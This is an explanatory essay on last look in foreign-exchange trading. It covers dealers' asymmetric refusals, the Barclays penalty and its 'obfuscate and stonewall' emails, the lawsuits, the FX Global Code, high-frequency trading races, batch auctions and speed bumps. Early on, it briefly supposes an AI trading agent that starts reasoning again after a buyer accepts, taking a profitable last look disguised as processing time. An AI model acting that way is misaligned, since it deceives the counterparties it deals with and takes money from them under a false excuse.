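An AI agent that makes offers has a worse version of the dealer's problem because it is slow. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people had AI help in a three-player bargaining game with 60-second turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained slightly better in simulations but took more than 40 seconds, so the researchers didn't use it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster or use the time for more reasoning.

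At the currency volatility used earlier, a typical price move over even ten seconds exceeds the whole spread. An agent that worked out each currency quote afresh and then had to honour it would be easy to snipe.

Stock and authority can go stale as well as price. In the bargaining game, every trade changes what the players hold and which trades they can still make. The game avoids conflicts by letting only one player make an offer at a time, but a real market doesn't have this restriction. An agent selling machine parts might offer the same 200 gearboxes to six buyers, and two might accept within a second of each other. Or the agent's principal might have lowered the agent's spending limit since the offer was made. A final check of price, stock and authority seems reasonable in these cases, for the same reason Whelan gave for currency dealers.

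But the check doesn't need a language model. Ordinary software can compare a price with a limit, count the gearboxes and look up the agent's authority in a fraction of a second. The agent can do its slow thinking beforehand and set the limits when it makes the offer. According to *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026), banks are already using Claude and other models to help build bots that answer price requests rapidly. A model can help write a trading program without answering each client itself.

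If the agent instead starts reasoning again after the buyer accepts, it gets a last look of ten or forty seconds, which its operator could truthfully describe as processing time. By the earlier figures, a forty-second last look is worth more than an honest trade earns.

A proposal by XTX Markets, a trading firm that competes with the banks, suggests how to deal with that excuse. *XTX Paper Takes Aim at "Invisible Tax" from Hold Times* (Lambert, 2021) reports that the firm suggested tying any permitted wait to the time a dealer usually takes to receive a market update and produce its next price. The same test would work for an AI agent, which does not need forty seconds to decide whether to honour an offer if it can change its offers in a tenth of a second.

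### A check or a wait

The case for protection is strongest when the dealer checks the price the moment a request arrives. The dealer can see without waiting whether its current price already differs from the one the client accepted. According to XTX Markets' *Our Market Making Principles*, the firm checks the price as soon as it receives a request and adds no holding time.

Spraying is the best argument for waiting longer. When a trader sends requests to ten venues at once, the price may not have moved by the time the first request arrives, so checking the price immediately would not reveal the damage that appears a little later. In the model with fast and slow traders, the broker decides using a later price, which momentum makes more informative.

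But a wait also lets the dealer refuse clients who didn't spray their orders. Dealers have other ways to handle spraying. They can offer a separate price to clients who trade their full amount with one dealer, which XTX prefers for its direct clients. They can also charge more to clients whose trades regularly lose them money. XTX argues that this is what spreads are for, although as a fast dealer it would gain from a ban on waiting. Its argument is weaker on anonymous venues, where the dealer doesn't know whom to charge, and XTX concedes that a wait has some justification there. The venue could also make the price check itself, which would keep the protection but remove the dealer's discretion.

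Dealers disagree about whether extra hold time benefits clients. In *A Glimpse Inside the Strange World of Last Look* (Lambert, 2021), JP Morgan called it a "misconception" that extra hold time allows tighter spreads, and said its own spreads were competitive without it. BNP Paribas dropped an added delay of 150 milliseconds but kept a check that typically takes up to 25 milliseconds, according to FX Markets' *BNPP, BofA and Nomura ditch last look add-on*. If large dealers can manage without the added delay, it is hard to argue that they need it to survive. *Last look add-on is disappearing. Is that good for the market?* reported that market participants were still divided over whether clients would be better off without it.

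The argument for protection also supports symmetry. A dealer that wants to avoid trading at wrong prices should also object to a price that is wrong in its own favour, or at least pass the difference on. In Golden's article, Mohamed Hajibe of the bank Swissquote defended last look as fair when it is "purely symmetric".

### Are clients repaid?

Asymmetric refusal could still be a fair bargain if dealers return its value to clients in tighter spreads. They do in the model with fast and slow traders, because it assumes that competition leaves brokers with no profit. The model also assumes that everyone knows the threshold for refusal. Real clients see the spread before they trade, but they learn how often a dealer refuses only by keeping records.

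Dealers still compete to some extent when refusals are hidden. Rivals must match the tight quotes that refusals make possible or lose business, so much of the value of refusing may return to clients. But a client can't tell whether a tight price comes from an efficient dealer or from one that will refuse a third of its requests. A dealer that honours nearly all its quotes therefore looks expensive and may lose business. XTX says that other dealers' waits distort competition in this way.

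XTX's published data came from a single client, but they fit this account. In one part of the client's business, a dealer refused 3.1% of requests in February 2020, 60.6% in March, when the pandemic made prices swing wildly, and 2.3% in April. The dealer's share of the trades went from 27% to 25% to 24%. Some of the March refusals may have been honest protection, since this part of the business tends to attract more aggressive trading. Still, the client hardly reacted when the dealer refused more than half its requests. It apparently didn't notice the refusals, so the dealer lacked the reason that Barzykin's dealer has to refuse less.

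Lambert's other article covers a different client, which dealt with 25 firms over one month. The two dealers that won the most trades were much slower to refuse than to accept. Ten of the 25 firms took less than ten milliseconds on average to accept a trade, so the client had plenty of faster dealers to choose from.

Some clients' own rules make this worse. The Full FX's *What is the FX Market Going to Do About Last Look?* points out that many policies on getting clients the best deal focus on trading at the best quoted price. A trader can follow such a policy without ever measuring what refusals cost.

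Accounts differ on whether accepting last look saves clients money overall. Jamie Singleton of Cürex, a venue that bars last look, told Golden that clients who accept it to save on spreads get "minimal or no benefit". Donovan's account of StoneX suggests that a client that counts refusals can get good service. Both have a commercial interest, and neither gave figures that would settle the question.

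Even if dealers return every dollar on average, they may not return it to the clients who lost it. Clients who trade in quiet markets get the tighter spread and are rarely refused. The importer in Ohio is probably one of them in most months. But in a month like March 2020, it would have been paying for other clients' tight spreads when waiting for another quote would have hurt it most.

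## The view that late refusal is an option taken from the client

The importer might agree to pay for other clients' tight spreads in a bad month if a dealer explained the bargain and offered something in return. Critics of last look object that dealers often did neither. They regard the right to refuse late as an option with a price, and say a dealer who uses it without telling the client has taken it from the client. Their best evidence is messages between staff at one large bank.

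### The "profit check" at Barclays

On 18 November 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services imposed a $150 million penalty on Barclays for misusing last look. It also ordered the bank to dismiss its global head of automated trading in bonds, currencies and commodities. The penalty brought Barclays' total payments to the department over foreign exchange to $635 million, according to the law firm Shearman's *US New York State Department of Financial Services Enforcement Order against Barclays* (2015).

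Euromoney's *Barclays' FX fine* describes how the bank's system worked. About 80% of the bank's currency trading was electronic. Some customers clicked on prices on a screen, while others connected their own software to the bank's platform. Barclays treated a software connection as a clear sign that the customer could snipe, so its systems held every order that arrived that way for some milliseconds. The system refused the order if the price moved against the bank by more than a set amount during the wait, but let the trade through if the price moved against the customer.

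An AI agent would also connect through software, so under this rule the system would have treated it as a likely sniper even if it took thirty seconds to think.

The regulator accepted that dealers need some defence against faster traders. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that the regulator did not charge Barclays for having last look. It objected, as quoted by Alliance News, that Barclays used last look "as a general filter" against orders it expected to lose money on. The bank did not try to separate snipers from customers who happened to trade at a lucky moment, and many of the trades it refused between 2009 and 2014 did not come from snipers.

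That last finding proves less than it seems to, because a dealer acting in good faith would produce the same result. Suppose snipers send 5% of requests, and a price check after half a second catches 90% of them. By the earlier formula, the same check would refuse about 7% of ordinary requests. Because ordinary clients send the other 95% of requests, they would receive about 61% of the refusals. A dealer can tell snipers from lucky clients more accurately by looking at each client's record, since only a sniper's trades repeatedly lose the dealer money, but Barclays went by the type of connection instead.

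The emails are harder to excuse. In October 2008, an employee in New York wrote that last look would let traders "profit check" orders, and told colleagues to blame refusals on latency and never to discuss profit and loss with the client. In 2011, the head of automated currency trading told staff not to tell the bank's own sales team about the feature and, if anyone asked, to "just obfuscate and stonewall". Later that year, the same manager suggested blaming a burst of refusals on a weekend software update. Two years after the "stonewall" email, according to Courthouse News, a support employee was telling colleagues to say they could not confirm or deny that last look existed.

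These answers undermine the usual defence of last look, which is that clients can count refusals and leave a dealer that refuses too often. A client that believes it has hit a software fault has no reason to leave, and it can't ask for a better price in return for an option it doesn't know it has given. Barclays may have returned some of the option's value through tighter spreads, since it had to compete for business. The emails don't show whether it did, and its clients couldn't judge whether the exchange was fair.

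Barclays made its refusals symmetric in September and October 2014, after the investigation had begun. It forgot to update one trading platform, so 7% of its volume stayed under the old rule until August 2015.

### What the courts have and haven't decided

Barclays' clients also sued. Law360's *Axiom Investment Advisors, LLC v. Barclays Bank PLC et al* records a $50 million settlement of a class action, a lawsuit that one or a few plaintiffs bring on behalf of many. A settlement is not a finding that the bank did wrong.

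The same plaintiff did worse against Deutsche Bank, which it accused of delaying matched orders for its own benefit at the expense of thousands of clients. In February 2017 a judge dismissed some of the claims but thought the bank might have breached its contracts, according to Law360's *Axiom Investment Advisors, LLC et al v. Deutsche Bank AG*. In September 2018 the judge refused to let the clients sue as a group, because each would have to show whether it had known about last look. Cornerstone Research's *Axiom Investment Advisors LLC et al. v. Deutsche Bank AG* quotes the judge as saying that last look was commonly known in the market as protection against predatory trading. Cornerstone supplied the bank's expert witnesses, so it had reason to choose that passage.

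The ruling shows why private lawsuits are a weak check on late refusal, though it did not decide whether Deutsche Bank had treated anyone unfairly. A client may know that last look exists without knowing how long its own dealer waits or which trades the dealer refuses, and some clients will know more than others. If clients can't sue together, most won't sue, just as the importer in Ohio would not hire a lawyer over a refusal that cost it $200.

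A continuing case concerns a subtler advantage at Currenex, which belongs to the bank State Street and runs a platform where many dealers' quotes compete. The plaintiffs say Currenex told users that when two dealers quoted the same price, the trade went to whoever had quoted first, with priority for dealers who did not use last look. They allege that it secretly let Goldman Sachs, the trading firm HC Technologies and State Street itself win these ties. According to The Full FX's *Judge Backs Plaintiffs in Currenex Case, With a “But”*, the plaintiffs claim these firms could wait at a worse price and then jump to the front of the queue for the client requests they liked.

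If the allegation is true, the favoured firms had something like a last look on other dealers' business. They could see requests first, take the ones that looked profitable and leave the rest to whoever was at the front of the queue, while ordinary dealers had to post the best price and risk it going stale. The other dealers would then face more adverse selection and would probably widen their spreads for everyone.

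The plaintiffs also allege that a Currenex executive gave HC Technologies administrator access to the platform, allowing it to see every participant's orders.

No court has yet ruled on whether any of this happened. Lambert (2026), in *New York Court Grants Class Action Status to Currenex Plaintiffs*, reports that in June 2026 a federal judge allowed hundreds of firms to sue together on most of the claims, though not for unjust enrichment. An economist working for the plaintiffs estimated the extra trading costs at $1 billion to $1.35 billion. According to FX News Group's *Currenex seeks production of 15 emails in lawsuit*, Currenex has argued that the suit, filed in August 2021, may have come too late because some emails appear to mention claims against it as early as 2018. XTX Markets, which has campaigned against added hold times, is one of the firms representing the class.

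Three dealers told Lambert, with hindsight, that their results on Currenex had been surprisingly different from their results elsewhere. They were professional trading firms with good records of their own trades, yet if the allegations are right, they did not recognise the cause for years.

### A large client studies its own refusals

In December 2015, a month after the Barclays order, NBIM published a study of last look that drew on its own currency trades. Like the importer, the fund often has to buy a currency by a certain date to pay for something else, but it trades in very large amounts and employs people to analyse the results.

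NBIM says the client gives up an option that takes effect only when the price moves past the dealer's tolerance. Say the tolerance is one basis point and the importer has asked to buy $1 million worth of euros. If the euro rises by 0.9 basis points, the importer keeps its deal and is $90 better off than if it had waited. If the euro rises by 1.1 basis points, the dealer refuses, and the importer loses the whole $110, not just the $10 beyond the tolerance.

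Stevenson measured volatility of about 540 basis points a day just before real requests. At that level, a dealer that waits half a second would refuse about 22% of requests on these terms, at an average cost to the client of about $39 per request. Symmetric rejection gives the client a matching option. If price moves are random, the client's option is worth the same $39, so the two cancel out. Several of NBIM's dealers had been unable or unwilling to offer symmetric rejection.

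NBIM recorded how often each dealer refused trades and how prices and the dealer's own quotes moved afterwards. Refusal rates varied widely between dealers. They did not generally rise with trade size or volatility, and NBIM concluded that risk management played little part in the decision to refuse.

That conclusion is open to doubt. With a fixed spread and a half-second wait, doubling volatility from 100 to 200 basis points a day would raise the refusal rate from 7% to 23%, whether the dealer wanted protection or profit. A flat refusal rate is therefore evidence against both explanations. The dealers may have widened their spreads and tolerances when markets were volatile, which would have kept the rate steady, or they may have refused trades for reasons unrelated to price, such as credit limits.

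NBIM found "some evidence" that large price moves after a refusal tended to go against the fund, but it gave no figure and warned that the pattern might reflect the particular period and currencies. Even a strong pattern would be ambiguous. If the euro keeps rising after a dealer refuses to sell, the dealer may have bought euros itself or let others learn of the client's order. But the euro may also have been rising for reasons unrelated to the dealer, in which case the refusal protected the dealer from a loss.

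NBIM conceded that investors got tighter spreads and larger quotes without disproportionate costs from refusals on average, probably because dealers competed hard for business. It also compared currencies with US shares, where quotes are firm and dealers protected themselves by offering small amounts and constantly revising their quotes. Traders cancelled about 20 of every 21 standing orders before anyone dealt on them. A client also goes without a trade when a dealer cancels a firm quote before the client reaches it, although the dealer doesn't learn what the client wanted.

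However, the fund's good experience may not extend to other clients. NBIM kept close records on its dealers and chose among them afresh for each order, so a dealer that treated it badly could expect to lose business quickly. A client that didn't keep such records might have fared worse with the same dealers.

NBIM wanted dealers to use the waiting time only for comparing prices, to disclose their thresholds, and to keep timestamps that someone could audit. It did not ask regulators to abolish last look. It also argued that secrecy was unfair to other dealers, since a dealer that refuses asymmetrically can quote a better price than one that doesn't. The platforms could see every client's refusals and were best placed to police them, but NBIM thought how they earned money gave them little reason to try.

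### How the guidance tightened

At the time of the Barclays penalty, David Mercer, who ran the trading venue LMAX Exchange and had campaigned against last look, told Euromoney that the practice would inevitably be gone within five years. Instead of abandoning last look, the industry wrote rules for it.

Principle 17 of the FX Global Code, published in May 2017, covers last look. The first version said that a dealer's trading on a client's request while the client waits was "likely" to be inconsistent with good practice. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC) then asked the industry for comments and received 33 responses. In December 2017 it removed the word "likely", as FX Markets' *GFXC publishes final word on last look* reports, and stated that firms should not use the client's information in this way. LeapRate notes that the revision allowed for openly agreed "cover and deal" arrangements.

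This still allowed a dealer to wait and watch the price, as long as it didn't trade. The committee's August 2021 report on last look advised against any wait beyond the time needed for the validity and price checks. Banks including BNP Paribas, Bank of America and Nomura then dropped their added delays.

The option formula gives a rough estimate of what such a change is worth. BNP Paribas removed a 150-millisecond delay and kept a check of up to 25 milliseconds. In a calm market, the full 175 milliseconds would be worth about 3 cents per $1 million to a dealer with the half-spread used earlier. At Stevenson's higher volatility, it would be worth about $16, and the remaining 25 milliseconds about $1.60. Dropping the delay therefore removed about nine tenths of the option's value at that volatility. The true saving is probably smaller, because dealers widen their spreads in busy markets, which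 makes the right to refuse less valuable.

Later revisions have addressed other subjects. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the latest version, dated December 2024, changed five of the code's 55 principles, covering the risk that one side pays and the other does not, openness about certain transaction types, and the use of client data on trading platforms. The committee also expanded its disclosure cover sheets, standard forms that dealers and platforms can fill in to help clients compare them.

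Few firms use these forms, according to the GFXC's *Minutes* (2026) of its June meeting in Toronto. The working group responsible for the forms blamed low awareness and their being voluntary and separate from the code. The minutes record no discussion of hold times or refusals.

The committee will review the code again in 2027. Its list of possible topics includes new technology, pre-hedging, the cover sheets and how far the code should apply to smaller firms. Last look is not on the list, though firms could still raise it in the survey on the review's priorities. Lambert (2026) reported in *GFXC Officially Launches Latest FX Global Code Survey* that the survey had opened in August. The committee planned to discuss the results in December and publish a summary early in 2027.

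### Quick to accept, slow to refuse

Dealers that have stopped adding delays should take about as long to refuse a trade as to accept one, since both require the same checks. The available figures suggest that these times differed at some dealers, but the figures are too old or too poorly documented to describe the market in 2026.

The two busiest dealers in the client records that Lambert published in 2021 are one example of late refusal. In another sample, whose date and compiler are uncertain, nine of the top 20 dealers took more than twice as long to refuse trades as to accept them, and one took more than 13 times as long. If that dealer accepted trades in 10 milliseconds, it took more than 130 milliseconds to refuse them.

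Critics see these delays as dealers using the option. A dealer can accept at once when the price is comfortably in its favour. When the price has moved against it, the dealer gains by waiting a little in case the price comes back and makes the trade profitable, and it refuses only when time runs out. Clients who are refused therefore wait longest, and then have to start again in a market that has had more time to move away from them.

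Refusals may also take longer for innocent reasons. They cluster in busy markets, when every computer in the chain is slower, so even a dealer that treats each request identically would show longer average times for refusals. A few requests that fail because a connection timed out could raise the average a great deal. A request that nears a credit limit may need a second check before the dealer turns it down. And a dealer working under cover and deal has to try to buy the currency before it knows whether it can.

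These explanations predict different patterns of delay. A busy market should also slow acceptances made in the same second, and timeouts should raise the average much more than the median. Delays from extra credit checks should not depend on which way the price has moved. A dealer that holds requests in the hope of a better price would be slow mainly when the price had just moved against it. An average refusal time can't distinguish between these explanations, so these ratios justify asking a dealer questions but don't establish misconduct.

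Equal response times would not remove the dealer's option either, because a dealer that answers every request in exactly 20 milliseconds can still choose to refuse only the trades that would lose it money.

### Trading while the client waits

The code treats a dealer's trading differently depending on who has committed at that moment.

| When the dealer trades on the request | Has the client committed? | Has the dealer committed? | What the code allows |
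|---|---|---|---|
| After the client asks for a price but before it asks to deal | No | No | Pre-hedging, if the dealer is open about it and means to benefit the client |
| While the dealer is deciding whether to accept | Yes | No | No trading on the client's information, except under cover and deal |
| After the dealer accepts | Yes | Yes | Ordinary hedging |

The middle row has the strictest rule because the dealer knows the most and risks the least at that point. NBIM explains that when a client asks several dealers for a price, each learns the currency and the amount but not whether the client is buying or selling. The dealer that receives the order also learns which it is. On an anonymous platform, the dealer still doesn't know who the client is, so the information is worth less.

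In the earlier order for $500 million worth of euros, buying $100 million worth moves the price by one basis point. If a dealer receives the order, buys $100 million worth for itself during the wait and then refuses, the client still has to buy all $500 million worth elsewhere, which pushes the price up another five basis points. The dealer's holding gains a further $50,000 on paper, although selling it would push the price back down somewhat. The dealer makes this gain because it refused the client, whereas a firm quote would have obliged it to supply the euros.

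In a cover and deal arrangement, a client that sees only an acceptance or a refusal can't check whether the dealer passed on everything it bought. The client has to rely on the dealer's word or on an auditor with access to the dealer's trades.

The work on pre-hedging by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, may not cover the waiting period. Its November 2025 definition, as CMS summarised it, covers trading before the client has agreed to the terms. With last look, the dealer decides whether to accept the trade after the client has agreed. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes a dealer's trading during the wait, and IOSCO's advice on consent and client benefit would not apply. Principle 17 does cover this trading, but only as good practice in the currency market. National regulators could cover it when they put IOSCO's recommendations into their own rules, or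 they could use existing laws against the misuse of client information.

When market participants asked for stricter limits on pre-hedging, the GFXC replied that its code is based on principles and does not prescribe sizes, according to *GFXC sees no changes to code on pre-hedging*. IOSCO's recommendations have now put the subject back on the GFXC's list for 2027.

### What a voluntary code could change

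The clearest change is in how long dealers wait. Before 2021, several large banks described an added delay as ordinary protection. Few dealers would defend one in public now, and Barzykin, writing from inside the industry, says institutions have cut hold time to zero. The code probably contributed, because the named banks acted after the committee published its guidance. But by then they had other reasons to act, including the Barclays penalty, the lawsuits and the client records that XTX and Lambert had published.

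The code also made it easier for a client to complain. In 2011 a Barclays customer who asked about refusals had no agreed standard to point to. A client today can ask whether its dealer has signed the code, adds any delay or trades during the wait. Signing is a public statement, which a regulator or a court could hold against a dealer that lies about these things.

But the code has left the option in place. It does not forbid asymmetric refusal if the dealer discloses how price moves affect its decision. That disclosure helps only clients who read it and can compare it with other dealers' disclosures, a comparison the cover sheets were supposed to make easy. The code also does not require dealers to publish how often they refuse, so a client can learn this only from its own trades or from what other clients choose to reveal.

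The code has also spread slowly. The committee's index listed 1,549 commitments in June 2026. Indonesia's register had recently added 120 at once, while only 18 other firms and institutions had joined during the year. The committee is still writing to large investors and companies that have not signed.

Penalties and lawsuits have more force, but they come late. Barclays had used its filter for at least five years before it changed the system, and the Currenex plaintiffs were still waiting for a ruling on the facts almost five years after they sued. In both cases, most of the evidence was in internal documents that clients could not see.

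Automated trading has made the question of responsibility more pressing. At the June meeting, a panel that included XTX, Goldman Sachs and the platform 360T discussed systems that trade without a person approving each deal. The panel held that firms using such systems should still follow the code, and that the people who run the business concerned should remain responsible. A separate working group is studying whether AI calls for changes to the code. Under the panel's approach, a firm could not excuse its AI broker's late refusals by saying that nobody had told the broker to refuse. But the code covers only foreign exchange, so it would not apply if the same broker kept a supplier of machine parts waiting.

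## The view that the market's rules are at fault

The FX Global Code aims to improve how dealers behave. Some economists think behaviour is the wrong thing to fix. They trace timing gains to exchanges that handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival, and argue that these gains would exist whoever did the trading. Honest firms would race for them as hard as dishonest ones, and AI agents presumably would too.

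*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) makes this argument about the continuous limit order book, the design that most stock and futures exchanges use. The book is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Traders can add an offer, cancel it or accept someone else's at any moment, and the exchange's computer processes their messages one at a time.

### One cancellation against four orders

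Consider a share worth $100 and five trading firms with equally fast computers. One of them acts as the dealer. It offers 100 shares at $100.02, bids for 100 at $99.98 and replaces each offer as soon as someone takes it. Investors trade with it 40 times an hour for their own reasons. Ten times an hour, public news moves the value of the share by 10 cents.

When good news arrives, all five firms see it at the same instant. The share is now worth $100.10, but the dealer is still offering it at $100.02. The dealer sends a message to cancel, and the other four send orders to buy. The exchange has to handle one message first, and which one is a matter of chance. The dealer cancels in time in one case out of five. Otherwise it loses 8 cents a share, or $8 in all, to a firm that had no more information than the dealer did.

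Competition sets the half-spread at 2 cents. Call the half-spread h, the number of investors' trades per hour a, the number of news events per hour b, the size of each price jump J and the number of firms N. Per share, the dealer earns

a·h − b·(J − h)·(N − 1)/N

and each of the other firms earns

b·(J − h)/N

Any firm can choose either role, so the two amounts must be equal. Setting them equal gives a·h = b·(J − h), and therefore

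h = b·J/(a + b)

With 40 trades and ten news events an hour, and jumps of 10 cents, h is 2 cents. Investors pay the dealer $80 an hour through the spread. The dealer loses $64 of that to snipers and keeps $16. Each of the other four firms wins two races an hour and also makes $16.

Now suppose one firm buys a faster connection. It wins every race, so the others must buy one too or stop racing. Once all five have it, each wins two races an hour as before but must also pay for the equipment. If that costs each firm $16 an hour, it uses up the whole profit. Investors gain nothing, because neither the number of firms nor the speed of their computers appears in the formula for h. They still pay $80 an hour, which now pays for cables and microwave links.

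The earlier model of last look takes it as given that some traders are fast. In this account, firms become fast because it is profitable, and one firm can be both sniper and victim within the same hour. If this account is right, last look moves some of the loss from dealers to clients without removing its cause, which is the reward for arriving first.

### What failed orders revealed in London

Races are hard to see in ordinary exchange data, which record completed trades and successful cancellations but not the attempts of firms that arrive too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these records, which contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350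 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the later sender to have been reacting to the earlier one, within at most 500 microseconds (half a millisecond).

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but tiny variations in the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day and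 accounted for 22% of the value traded.

The researchers measured what a race was worth by comparing the race price with the market price ten seconds later, a comparison traders call a markout. The average prize in a FTSE 100 race was only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money after one second. But there were so many races that the profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. The second figure better measures what other investors pay, which is 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase.

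Although 53 pence matters little to a saver, the equivalent on billions of pounds of trades matters to a large fund. The average spread in the data was just over three basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimated that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. They measured the London profits, but the 17% is a theoretical prediction that assumes dealers would pass on the whole saving, and they extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange in 2015.

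Six firms won 82% of the races but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers took. Slower firms had posted the rest, which doesn't fit the example of five equal firms, so the researchers extended the model to allow for this. A slow dealer gets sniped every time but can still break even at the same spread. It can survive without joining the arms race, but it loses everything it collects from investors ($80 in the example) to firms that did join.

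### Computers also made trading cheaper

Other studies found that automated trading helped investors. Aldridge cites a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in 2014 that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which moves prices closer to what shares are worth.

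These findings are compatible with the London ones because they answer a different question. Trading got cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change brought clear benefits. They add that most of the fall in costs seems to have come early, between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. A computerized dealer can be far cheaper than a human one and still charge a spread that includes the cost of being sniped. To judge the exchange's rules, one has to compare trading under different rules with the same computers.

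The studies are evidence against the cruder argument that fast automated trading is itself the harm. A rule that banned computers from trading, or slowed them all to human speed, would probably cost investors more than the races do.

### Selling at the same instant

Budish and his colleagues wanted exchanges to use batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then clear them together at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

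Suppose the same five firms are trading when good news arrives in the middle of an interval, making the share worth $100.10. The dealer usually has plenty of time to cancel its offer at $100.02. If it fails to, the other four firms each want its 100 shares. If they all bid $100.02, they would get 25 shares each, and any of them could get all 100 by bidding $100.03. Another would then bid $100.04. Since the bids are sealed and the firms can foresee all this, they bid about $100.10 from the start. The auction clears at about that price, so the dealer sells its shares for what they are worth, whereas in the continuous market the first firm to arrive would have paid $100.02.

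A batch auction protects the dealer by giving it time and by making the snipers compete on price. Extra time would do little for an AI agent that needs ten seconds to reconsider an offer, because it would miss the deadline for dozens of auctions. Competition would still protect the agent, as long as at least two faster firms wanted what it was selling.

Speed still has a little value. If the dealer is ten microseconds slower than its rivals, only they can react to news that arrives in the last ten microseconds before the auction closes. With auctions every tenth of a second, this affects one news event in 10,000.

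The main drawback is delay. With auctions every tenth of a second, a trader waits a twentieth of a second on average, which no human would notice. Longer intervals matter more, because nobody can learn a new price from a trade until the next auction. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu in which markets should clear in step with scheduled news, but much more often than news arrives if its timing is unpredictable, because traders otherwise have to wait to act on it.

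Batches can also depend on the market they are meant to replace. Aldridge reports that when the European securities regulator reviewed periodic auctions in 2019, 99.9% of the orders in them were priced from an outside source, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions may have spared their users from races, but they relied on a continuous market for their prices.

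According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the major exchanges have not adopted the full proposal, although Turquoise, a platform of the London Stock Exchange, has run auctions at random moments every few seconds. One large exchange used batch auctions for years before giving them up.

### Taiwan moves the other way

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange cleared orders about every five seconds. On 23 March it switched to continuous trading, keeping auctions only at the open and close. The switch let researchers compare the two designs on the same shares, though the pandemic was disrupting markets at the time.

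Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies from November 2019 to July 2020, using South Korean shares as a comparison to allow for the pandemic. After the switch to continuous trading, dealers lost substantially more to adverse selection, as Budish and his colleagues would predict. The rest of the spread, which covers dealers' other costs and their profits, shrank by less than these losses grew, so trading became more expensive overall. In the less actively traded shares, the two changes cancelled out. The switch had a mixed effect on how accurately prices reflected information.

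Trading volume rose too, probably because of sniping. The abstract of a later version, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), adds that some ordinary trading disappeared but arbitrage increased by more. This helps explain why exchanges keep continuous trading, since they charge by volume and a race produces trades whether or not investors benefit.

Citadel Securities, a large market maker, read the same event differently. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that continuous trading brought lower spreads, more volume and more stable prices. A firm that trades at high speed has an interest in that conclusion, but independent research supports part of it. Aldridge describes a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang in which trading conditions and price accuracy improved significantly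 for small and medium-sized companies. In that study, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. A batch auction doesn't display a spread at every moment as a continuous market does, so Indriawan and colleagues had to infer one from the orders left over after each auction. Their method is reasonable, but a different one could change the estimated cost of trading before the switch, and therefore the comparison.

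According to Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange introduced new order types on the same day as continuous trading, including "immediate or cancel" orders, which trade at once or are cancelled. More than 90% of the sniping attempts in London used such orders. Some of the effects the studies attribute to continuous trading may therefore come from the new order types, though these make little sense in an auction that clears every five seconds.

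The evidence from Taiwan is fairly good that batches restrain sniping in busy shares, but much weaker that they make trading cheaper for everyone. Taiwan's five-second interval was also 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and his colleagues suggested, so their proposal was not tested. A shorter interval would have kept most of the protection with far less waiting. An earlier change also supports a shorter interval. The exchange cut its interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang, whose study Aldridge also cites, found that market quality improved overall.

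### Slowing everyone, or everyone but the dealer

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. It is easier to introduce than a batch auction because the order book keeps working as before. Its effect depends on which messages it delays.

The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. If a delay like this applies equally to the dealer's cancellation and the four orders to buy, all five arrive later but in the same sequence, so the dealer still loses four races in five. A uniform delay helps only where some action is exempt from it, such as an exchange automatically repricing orders that track the market price while a sniper's order is still held up.

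An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would take a standing offer but lets cancellations through at once. In the example, a dealer that sees the news at the same time as everyone else then wins every race to cancel its offer before someone takes it. The dealer can also use this head start to practice last look with asymmetric rejection against ordinary investors through the exchange, by withdrawing its offer only if the price moves against it while their orders are waiting.

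Most of the differences favour the investor. The exchange sets the length of the delay and applies it to every dealer. The dealer doesn't see the waiting order, so it can't refuse a particular client or learn what that client wants. It can avoid a trade only by withdrawing its offer from everybody.

The option is also worth very little if the delay is as short as IEX's. Even at Stevenson's high estimate of volatility, a currency price typically moves only about a tenth of the half-spread in 350 microseconds. The delay matters when news makes the price jump, which is also when sniping happens.

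An investor who trades on several exchanges faces a greater risk. Suppose a fund tries to buy 100 shares on each of two exchanges, and only one of them has the asymmetric delay. The trade on the other exchange goes through first and becomes public. A fast dealer sees it and cancels its offer on the delayed exchange before the fund's second order arrives. Dealers would call this protection from spraying, but the fund might only have wanted 200 shares.

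The London data suggest that a short head start would help fewer dealers than one might expect. In the first 500 microseconds of a race, firms sent an average of about three messages to take the standing offer and only 0.4 to cancel it. In at least half of races, nobody tried to cancel. The slower firms that had posted most of the offers apparently did not react quickly enough to use a head start of a few hundred microseconds, so an asymmetric delay would mainly benefit dealers who had already paid for speed.

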